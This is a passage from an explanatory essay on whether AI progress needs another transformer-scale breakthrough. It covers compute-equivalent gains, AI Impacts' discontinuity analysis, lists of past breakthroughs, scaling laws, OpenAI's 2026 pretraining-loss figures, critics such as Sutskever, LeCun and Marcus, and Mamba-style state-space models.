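The last figure is for a transformer with the balance of model size and training data that developers favoured in 2020. They later learned to split extra compute equally between model size and training data, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was worth another factor of 3.7.

The two largest figures are the least certain because they come from extending curves measured on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain by 2023 from all the advances they considered at 3,360. When they made the gap between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating out five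 orders of magnitude".

The LSTM baseline may also be too weak, because researchers have spent years working out how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. But to make the comparison fairer, they tuned the learning rate of each design separately, checked that a second LSTM layer didn't help, and removed a standard training technique that was making the LSTM worse.

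Compute-equivalent gain also works poorly for advances in training method. The human feedback that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made the model more useful without lowering its pretraining loss, so this measure doesn't capture the improvement. The measure is easier to apply to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. That gain is larger than the lowest estimates for the transformer and far smaller than the highest, so published estimates can support either side of the question of whether reasoning models were a transformer-scale breakthrough.

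### Why a large gain can look small at first

If the LSTM and transformer curves are extended to smaller scales, they cross at about 10¹³ FLOPs, and below that the LSTM is better. Ho and colleagues also note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. A researcher who compared the two only on tiny models could have concluded that the transformer was a mistake.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that experiments on small models can miss important advances. The paper sorted advances in language models into those whose benefit depends on compute and those that help at any scale, then tested both kinds on a small model. The compute-dependent advances did nothing or made the model slightly worse, though they tend to be the most important at full scale. All of the compute-dependent advances studied changed the attention mechanism directly.

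Labs usually test ideas on small models first because large training runs are expensive. This works well for an advance that helps equally at every scale, but it may lead them to reject one whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest there could be designs that do worse than today's at small scales and better at large ones, and that a shortage of compute would make such designs harder to find and to use.

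Advances like the transformer may get easier to notice as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then be obviously better than an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. If that is right, it would be hard for the field to overlook such an advance for very long.

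Economists who model AI progress often treat better algorithms as a single number that multiplies compute, so doubling the number has the same effect as doubling the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this model is wrong because past gains have mostly favoured large scales. In an extreme alternative model, better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to use them, so a brilliant new design would have little immediate effect in a lab with a modest budget.

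### Did the transformer break a trend?

A breakthrough might also show up as a sudden jump on a graph. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for such jumps across the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until April 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new invention raises it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years.

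AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found that 20 of them contained a jump equal to at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate. It classed jumps of more than 10 years as moderate and more than 100 as large, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump convincing. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these results as an upper limit on how common jumps are.

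This test found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. More surprisingly, AlexNet also fell short of ten years. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, it mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this was a jump of three, four or six years, depending on how the error rate is transformed. Even that estimate is rough, because it is based on only two earlier years of data.

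AI Impacts did not study the transformer, but the estimates of its compute-equivalent gain allow a similar calculation. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a gain of 7.2 equals just under two years of progress, as Ho and colleagues also concluded, and a gain of 61 equals about four years. At that pace, the transformer would have needed a gain of about 33,000 to count as a ten-year jump.

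That eight-month figure includes the progress made with transformers, so the pace before 2017 may have been slower. At ImageNet's pace, a halving every 16 months, a gain of 61 equals almost eight years of progress, still below the threshold. The extrapolated gain of 352 equals about 11 years and would just pass, but it appeared gradually as developers increased compute between 2017 and 2023. The transformer therefore does not qualify as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

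It may still have changed the rate of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes a similar case in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1986 researchers found a new family of ceramic superconductors. The first was surprising mainly because theory seemed to rule it out, and its working temperature was not far above the previous record. The next year, a related material raised the record to over 90 kelvin, an increase equal to 140 years of progress at the old rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes the new technology more as a change in the rate of progress than as a single jump.

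The scaling curves suggest the transformer had a small initial advantage and a steeper slope. Its effect on the pace of algorithmic progress over time is less clear. Ho and colleagues compared that pace before and after several cutoff years. Progress was noticeably faster after the start of 2017, but the difference was usually slight with other cutoffs. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data were too sparse to rule out a smaller one.

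Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, point to a more recent and clearer change of slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The best models gained about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, although OpenAI did not announce o1 until September 2024.

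A more basic weakness of the trend test is that it does not measure importance. By AI Impacts' standard, penicillin caused no sudden break from the trend in American syphilis deaths. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was 400 years ahead of its trend, yet it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The result also depends on the measure. Aircraft improved gradually after 1903, but the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when planes had enough range to cross without stopping. Gradual progress in AI could likewise produce a sudden jump on a task that models can do only above some level of ability.

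### Counting breakthroughs in hindsight

Most people who say that AI needs one or two more breakthroughs are thinking of a list of past advances, not a compute calculation or a trend. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists six advances and uses them to forecast the next. Baciak and colleagues divide the history of AI into five eras separated by four transitions, then add three turning points within the current era.

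Ilya Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, after which the field returns to research, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. This implies turning points in 2012 and 2020.

The table combines the three lists. The strict count includes only new architectures, and the loose count includes any change in the field's basic approach.

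| Turning point | Who lists it | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | Alexander | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-based AI, after the Dartmouth conference of 1956 | Baciak and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | Alexander | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse of rule-based expert systems, 1986 | Baciak and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Deep learning, 2010 or 2012 | All three | No | Yes |
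| Transformer, 2017 | Alexander; Baciak and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling, with GPT-3, 2020 | Baciak and colleagues; Sutskever | No | Yes |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | Alexander; Baciak and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Alexander; Baciak and colleagues | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **3** | **9** |

By the strict count, there has been one transformer-scale breakthrough since 2010 and none since the transformer. By the loose count, there have been five since 2010, three of them since the transformer. A researcher who expects two more could therefore mean a kind of event that has happened once in 16 years or one that has happened five times.

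Some entries are open to dispute. Deep learning fails the strict test because AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design researchers had already used successfully on handwritten digits in 1989. A looser judge might count AlexNet as new because it was the first to work so well at that size. Scaling passes the loose test as a change in how labs made progress, but someone who defines a breakthrough as a new idea could leave it out. The loose count since the transformer would then fall to two.

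Sutskever places the transformer in the middle of his age of research, and his next age begins with the decision to scale it up. In the other two lists, the transformer is itself a turning point. Sutskever also has a commercial interest in the idea that research matters again, since he runs a company that depends on it.

Baciak and colleagues propose a formula for detecting turning points, but they have not yet applied it to real data. It calculates the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each AI system's share of all deployments. Entropy is high when many systems are in use and low when one dominates. They count a phase transition when H rises fast enough. They chose their eras by their own judgement instead. The formula might not have detected the transformer in 2017, when hardly anyone had deployed one.

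### From attention to wide adoption

The transformer's date is less clear than these lists make it seem, because earlier work led up to it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014, and Luong and colleagues refined it in 2015.

Researchers then applied attention within a single text, as in the "Maria lost her" example. This is called self-attention. By 2017, as Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge, others had used it for reading comprehension, summarisation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. All but a few of these systems also used a recurrent network.

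The Google team was the first to build a complete translation model from self-attention without recurrence. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Noam Shazeer proposed dividing the attention scores by √dₖ, running several attention heads in parallel and marking word positions without extra parameters. Much of the rest came from earlier work, including residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and make deep networks easier to train. The transformer, like AlphaGo, was therefore both a new idea and a new combination of existing ones.

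The transformer took years to be widely recognized as a breakthrough. In Ho and colleagues' data, the earliest transformer language model without an encoder dates from 2018. GPT-2 followed in 2019. That year's MLPerf, an industry benchmark of hardware speed, still included the recurrent model GNMT alongside a transformer. AI Impacts studied possible discontinuities to learn whether AI might progress suddenly. When it last substantially updated its list in April 2020, it had studied AlexNet and chess programs but not the transformer. GPT-3 appeared a few weeks later, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

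Part of this delay was technical, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute and its full value only became visible when someone paid for very large training runs. Alexander says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. He expects a shorter delay next time because the labs already have enough compute to scale up a promising new design quickly.

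The delay also means that the next breakthrough may already have happened. In 2019, a careful observer could have said that AI needed one more breakthrough when the most important one was already two years old. The same could be true now of a design published in 2024 or 2025 and tested only on small models. Forecasters' counts of the breakthroughs still needed therefore include any that have been published but not yet recognised.

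### The case for many small gains

Some evidence suggests that progress comes from many modest improvements, and that lists of breakthroughs are mostly constructed in hindsight. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given performance to halve: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 months from Dario Amodei, and 7.5 months from another study by Gundlach and colleagues. These estimates are similar despite using different data, which looks more like a steady trend than a series of leaps.

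Image recognition fits this view well. The 44-fold gain since AlexNet came in five steps, each from a different network, and the largest was a factor of 4.3. Hernandez and Brown credit several techniques, including residual connections, better ways of sizing networks, and automated searches for good designs. Most researchers they spoke to found the trend surprisingly regular. Other areas of computing show similar patterns. Software for one large class of optimisation problems, for example, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years.

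Ho and colleagues' estimates also suggest that most of the gain from better language model algorithms came from advances other than the transformer. The transformer's 7.2-fold gain was about 20% of the nine-year total on a logarithmic scale.

The lists show signs of storytelling, because their entries cluster in recent years. Alexander's list has no entries between 1967 and 2010 and four between 2010 and 2024. Baciak and colleagues list four transitions in the 74 years to 2017 and three more turning points in the next seven years. AI progress may have sped up, but people also tend to see more detail in recent events, and a list written in 2050 might merge the last three entries into one. *AI Generations* (2025) treats everything from the 1950s to the 2010s as a single phase of algorithmic innovation, and says deep learning could not have started without the decades of work before it.

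A smooth trend is weaker evidence for many small gains than it seems. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, and they say it cannot detect short speed-ups or slowdowns. Gundlach and colleagues show that a single invention can also produce a smooth curve. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and compute grows about fourfold a year, transformers will pull further ahead each year without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

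Gundlach and colleagues found little benefit from the many small changes they tested. They built a "retro" transformer by undoing four standard improvements made since 2017, such as a better way of marking word order. Multiplying the separate effects of these improvements suggested a 3.55-fold gain, but together they gave only a 1.33-fold gain. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each one contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than in the car it was made for. On their extrapolation, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain by 2023 on a logarithmic scale, and they conclude that progress came more in jumps than smoothly.

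Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs was a constant factor of 2, but Forethought points out that later work found it grows with scale, to perhaps 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs. That would reduce the transformer's share of the progress, though a few scale-dependent advances would still account for most of it.

Epoch AI raises a more serious objection, that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Labs now filter their text, pay for specialised material and train on text written by other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Better data could also explain why models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, which a steeper scaling curve cannot. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data,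 so they cannot rule this out.

The experiments suggest that language model architectures improved more through a few large advances than through many small ones, but they provide little evidence about the steady work on data, which is not on any of the three lists.

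## Could today's approach reach human level without another breakthrough?

The leading labs build their models in broadly the same way. They pretrain a large transformer, improve it with reinforcement learning, and then let it use tools and reason at length before answering. People who think the field needs no further breakthrough expect this method to reach human level with more compute, better data and steady refinement. The evidence for that view got stronger in 2026, although the labs' secrecy makes some of it hard to interpret.

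### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to the resources a developer spends on training it. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, led the best-known early study of them at OpenAI in 2020. A common form is the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and transformers, with L for the loss, C for the training compute and L∞ for the floor:

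L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Another version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = L∞ + a / N^α + b / D^β

Adding parameters without adding data reduces only the part of a model's loss that depends on its size, so the gains soon become very small. A shortage of text could therefore stop pretraining from improving even if chips stayed plentiful.

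Gundlach and colleagues found an α of 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, halving the gap between a model's loss and the floor takes about 1,700 times as much compute. If the loss starts 0.40 above the floor, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.077 and the second by 0.062. With a fixed design and compute that grows by the same factor every year, the loss should therefore keep falling, but a little more slowly each year.

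A scaling law predicts only a model's loss. To find out what a model can do at a given loss, researchers have to train it and test it. The argument that scaling leads to human-level AI therefore also depends on important new abilities continuing to appear as the loss falls, and the evidence that they will comes from past models.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI kept most of that history private until November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It gives figures for the company's base models, which have only been through pretraining, from GPT-3.5 onwards. The models are tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

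The table combines Pachocki's numbers with those Kaplan and Microsoft released in response. The last column shows Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
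| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | Not given |
| OpenAI model that solved open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | Not given |

Pachocki connects these losses with abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. He reports that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below a loss of 0.8. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving them one after another. On 5 December 2026 the Swedish news site Techkoll listed an OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional shape that can be continuously deformed into a sphere is the same as the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus.

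Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out when the figures came out that nobody had predicted the earlier ones either. Forecasters can extend the loss curve with some confidence, but they can't tell from it at what loss a model would match people at everything.

### Progress that the loss does not capture

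Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes on his blog, thezvi, that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. The one clear exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it can miss large gains in capability. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he found that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but capability scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is nearly three years of progress at the rate before reasoning models, about 8 points a year. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude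 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o1 but a worse score.

The view that current methods are enough gains support from large-scale reasoning training, which gives labs a second way to improve models and has not run out. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the capability trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One explanation is that OpenAI adopted reasoning training earlier. If so, the method doubled OpenAI's pace of progress for a year or more, and Anthropic got a similar gain by applying it later.

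The speed-up was not universal, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability and found no acceleration on one of them, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On these tasks, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Reasoning training may therefore improve models mainly on the kinds of task labs train them for.

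### Why did the loss fall so fast in 2026?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

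Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the multiple at four to ten, depending on how METR draws the lines. It also reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had never levelled off as OpenAI's had. The two companies use different test data, so their losses are not comparable, but a similar change at both makes it less likely that the OpenAI curve is a fluke.

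Since a fixed design should give diminishing returns, something must have changed. Compute is the most obvious candidate. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. Whether more compute could be enough depends on the loss floor, which OpenAI does not know. The table uses the scaling law above, with an α of 0.093, to estimate how much more compute would take a model from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76.

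| Assumed floor | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 6 times |
| 0.3 | About 17 times |
| 0.5 | About 100 times |

The floor can't be zero in practice, so sixfold is a minimum. These are rough illustrations, because the value of α comes from small models trained on web text and could be quite different for large models tested on code. Still, a lab might manage a sixfold increase in a year or so, while a hundredfold increase would almost certainly require better methods as well as more chips. Part of the fall in loss may also come from returning to larger models. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had already reached that level with a bigger model.

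Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and some took far less, so their improvement probably also came in good part from something other than compute.

Better data is another possible cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Because the training data varied, they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses. Better data improved the models as much as 12 times the compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent.

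Patel and Han doubt that the same ratio holds at the largest scales. A small model has little capacity, so careful selection of its training text matters a lot, whereas a huge model can absorb a much larger amount of mediocre text without harm. They also think recent model designs have been valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small runs would hardly reveal. But data could matter more than usual for OpenAI's chart because the test consists of code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may produce further gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the drop in its loss on code would overstate the model's general improvement.

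Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments", and less to AI doing some of the work. OpenAI has not specified what "research" means here, but it could be better data, a more efficient way of adjusting parameters, or a new architecture.

Outsiders cannot see whether a transformer-scale change has already happened inside a lab. The most useful missing evidence is a plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka would also like to see. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, compute would explain the fall in loss. A curve lower by a similar proportion at every scale would suggest better data or more efficient training. A steeper curve, with an advantage that grew with compute, would look much like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

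Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that OpenAI didn't need an exclusive secret to reach that level, although the two companies are close partners and may share other information too. The comparison doesn't explain how OpenAI got from there to 0.76.

The fall could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the shape of the curve. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a file is 100, its average loss per token is 0.91 when the tokenizer cuts the file into 110 tokens and 1.00 when it cuts the file into 100, though the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI's newer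 tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. That could have hidden some progress around 2024, making the flat part of the curve look flatter than it was. The change cannot explain a fall that began two years later. Reporting the loss per byte of text, as Microsoft has suggested, would remove the problem.

A stronger reason for caution is that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration in early 2026. On 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis that could explain this, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their ability comes from this and how much from pretraining. Gains from reasoning could have kept the indexes rising while the loss was flat, and gains from pretraining could have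 taken over in 2026. If they are right, progress has partly alternated between reasoning and pretraining, and the steep fall in loss does not mean that overall ability is growing seven times as fast.

### What critics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever's main objection is that models generalise much less well than people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice. A student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career, because their talent is more general. People also need surprisingly little experience to learn. Transformer gives the example of its own reporter, who learned to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

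The best evidence against Sutskever's argument in 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and it needed fewer moves than a typical human tester on 96% of the levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A system that could only repeat practised tasks should not be able to do that. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, notes that its environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the world. The flat trend on WeirdML V2 also fits Sutskever's argument. Models have clearly become better at handling new problems, but nobody has shown that they learn as much from a given amount of experience as people do.

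Yann LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and acting. Before leaving Meta, he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). The solved mathematical problems had answers that nobody had found before, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view, that a model trained to predict text can only rearrange what people have already written. Today's models also rely on more than scaling, since reinforcement learning lets them try things and learn from the results. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

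None of this involves physical skill, where LeCun's case remains strong. A language model that has been trained on every book about driving still cannot drive a car. How much that matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. Hassabis's definition includes control of a body, while Legg's minimal AGI covers only cognitive tasks.

Gary Marcus accepts that AI has improved, but in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he argues that much of the recent advance came from combining language models with symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules, such as code interpreters and software that checks results. He adds that a well-known METR chart, on which a Claude model had reached 16-hour tasks, counts a task length as within reach even if the model succeeds only half the time. When a higher success rate is required, the model can handle only much shorter tasks.

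Marcus is at least partly right about tools. WeirdML V2 does not allow external tools and shows no acceleration, although a lack of relevant training could also explain that. But OpenAI measures its loss on base models that have no tools, so tools cannot have caused the 2026 fall. His argument is also a better objection to pure scaling than to current methods as a whole, because every leading lab already uses code interpreters. If language models with such tools reached human level, Marcus could reasonably say he had been right about the need for symbols, but the field would not have needed another transformer-scale breakthrough.

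Hassabis points to uneven ability, a fault he calls jagged intelligence. In October 2026 he still dismissed high scores on fixed benchmarks as narrow optimisation, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Solving open problems is good evidence of the original thought that his definition of AGI requires, at least in mathematics, where a model can check its own steps and labs can reward correct answers. But ability is still uneven. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate an office process with many steps.

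These scores measure different things, so the gap between them is not a precise measure of unevenness. Still, the gap reverses the usual human order of difficulty, since far more people can learn an office procedure than can do research mathematics. Further scaling might raise the low scores too, as it has on many earlier benchmarks. But a system that solves famous problems and fails routine tasks would not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI or pass Legg's test for minimal AGI.

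### Benchmarks and real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks have exaggerated how much AI can do. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it in the AI's favour to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times higher for OpenAI (roughly nine hours).

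Part of this gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR times its benchmark tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project might be as much as ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves the benchmark figures three to four times too high. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied, so the gap was widening.

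Other evidence supports him. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that this happens because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real tasks depend on other people and changing goals. The measurements are also noisy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

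Naam's data are the most serious challenge to the idea that human-level AI is almost here, but they bear more on when it will arrive than on whether it needs a breakthrough. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and task lengths have doubled many times since 2020 under broadly the same approach. The data would be evidence for a missing breakthrough if the models failed because they cannot gradually learn a project and its people, as a new employee does. Neither company's figures distinguish such failures from ordinary mistakes.

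### Has AGI already arrived?

Several news outlets confirm that Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, he suggested that people would look back on this period as the time AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

He was speaking for himself, and OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. When asked whether the company was officially declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in its contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

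OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Astra does not appear to meet that standard. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and OpenAI's own staff could rely on the company's models for only about 15 minutes of work at an 80% success rate. The definition also does not exclude physical jobs, and Astra does none of them. The benchmarks do not compare Astra directly with human workers, so they cannot strictly disprove that it meets the definition, but nobody at OpenAI has published a comparison showing that it does.

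Jensen Huang's claim that AGI is already here has even less support. He made it on a podcast when asked how many years away AGI was, then said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents would build a company like Nvidia. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Marcus judged that Astra met only one or two of his ten criteria for AGI. When Brockman shared Huang's remarks, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

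## What might the next breakthrough be?

Most proposals for the next breakthrough aim for one of four things: a replacement for attention that needs less computation, the ability to keep learning after release, a model of how the world responds to actions, or learning by trial and error instead of from human text. Only the replacement for attention would clearly be a new architecture, as the transformer was. The others could come from new ways of training networks much like today's, so whether they count as transformer-scale depends on how the term is defined as well as on their results.

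### A running state in place of attention

A transformer computes a score for every pair of tokens, which comes to 10¹² scores for a million-token text. A language model needs only half of them because it never attends to later tokens. While generating text, it also has to keep a key and a value in memory for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

State-space models avoid both costs by going back to a fixed-size state and updating it once per token, which takes a million updates for a million tokens. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the best-known one, Mamba, in December 2023. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, reduce one head of its successor, Mamba-2, to two lines:

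Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + bₜuₜᵀ

rₜ = Hₜᵀcₜ

Here uₜ is the content of the new token and Hₜ is the state, a small table of numbers. The value aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, bₜ sets where in the state the new content goes, and cₜ sets which part of the state is read out as the result, rₜ. The network computes all three from the current token, so how much of the past it keeps can depend on what it is processing.

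In a small version of the "Maria lost her" example, the state has only two numbers and a is always 0.9, so the old state shrinks by a tenth with each new word. "Maria" has a content of 5, which goes into the first slot, so the state is (5, 0). "Lost" has a content of 3, which goes into the second slot, giving (4.5, 3). "Her" has a content of 1, which also goes into the second slot, giving (4.05, 3.7). If c for "her" picks out the first slot, the result is 4.05, which is 81% of the content of "Maria" and includes nothing from the other words.

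In general, the weight of an earlier token i in the result at position t is

(cₜ · bᵢ) × aᵢ₊₁ × aᵢ₊₂ × … × aₜ

The dot product works much like the match between a query and a key in attention. The other factors reduce the token's weight with distance. If every a is 0.9, a token 1,000 places back has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is effectively zero, but if every a is 0.999, it keeps 37% of its weight. A trained model can retain an important token by setting a close to 1 for the tokens that follow it.

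This design also solves the LSTM's problem with parallel chips. An LSTM passes its state through a curved function at every step, so the steps have to be computed in order. Mamba only multiplies the old state, H, and adds to it. Updating with a₁ and x₁ and then with a₂ and x₂ is the same as a single update, a₂a₁H + a₂x₁ + x₂. Processors can therefore compute the combined effects of many stretches of text at once and then join them.

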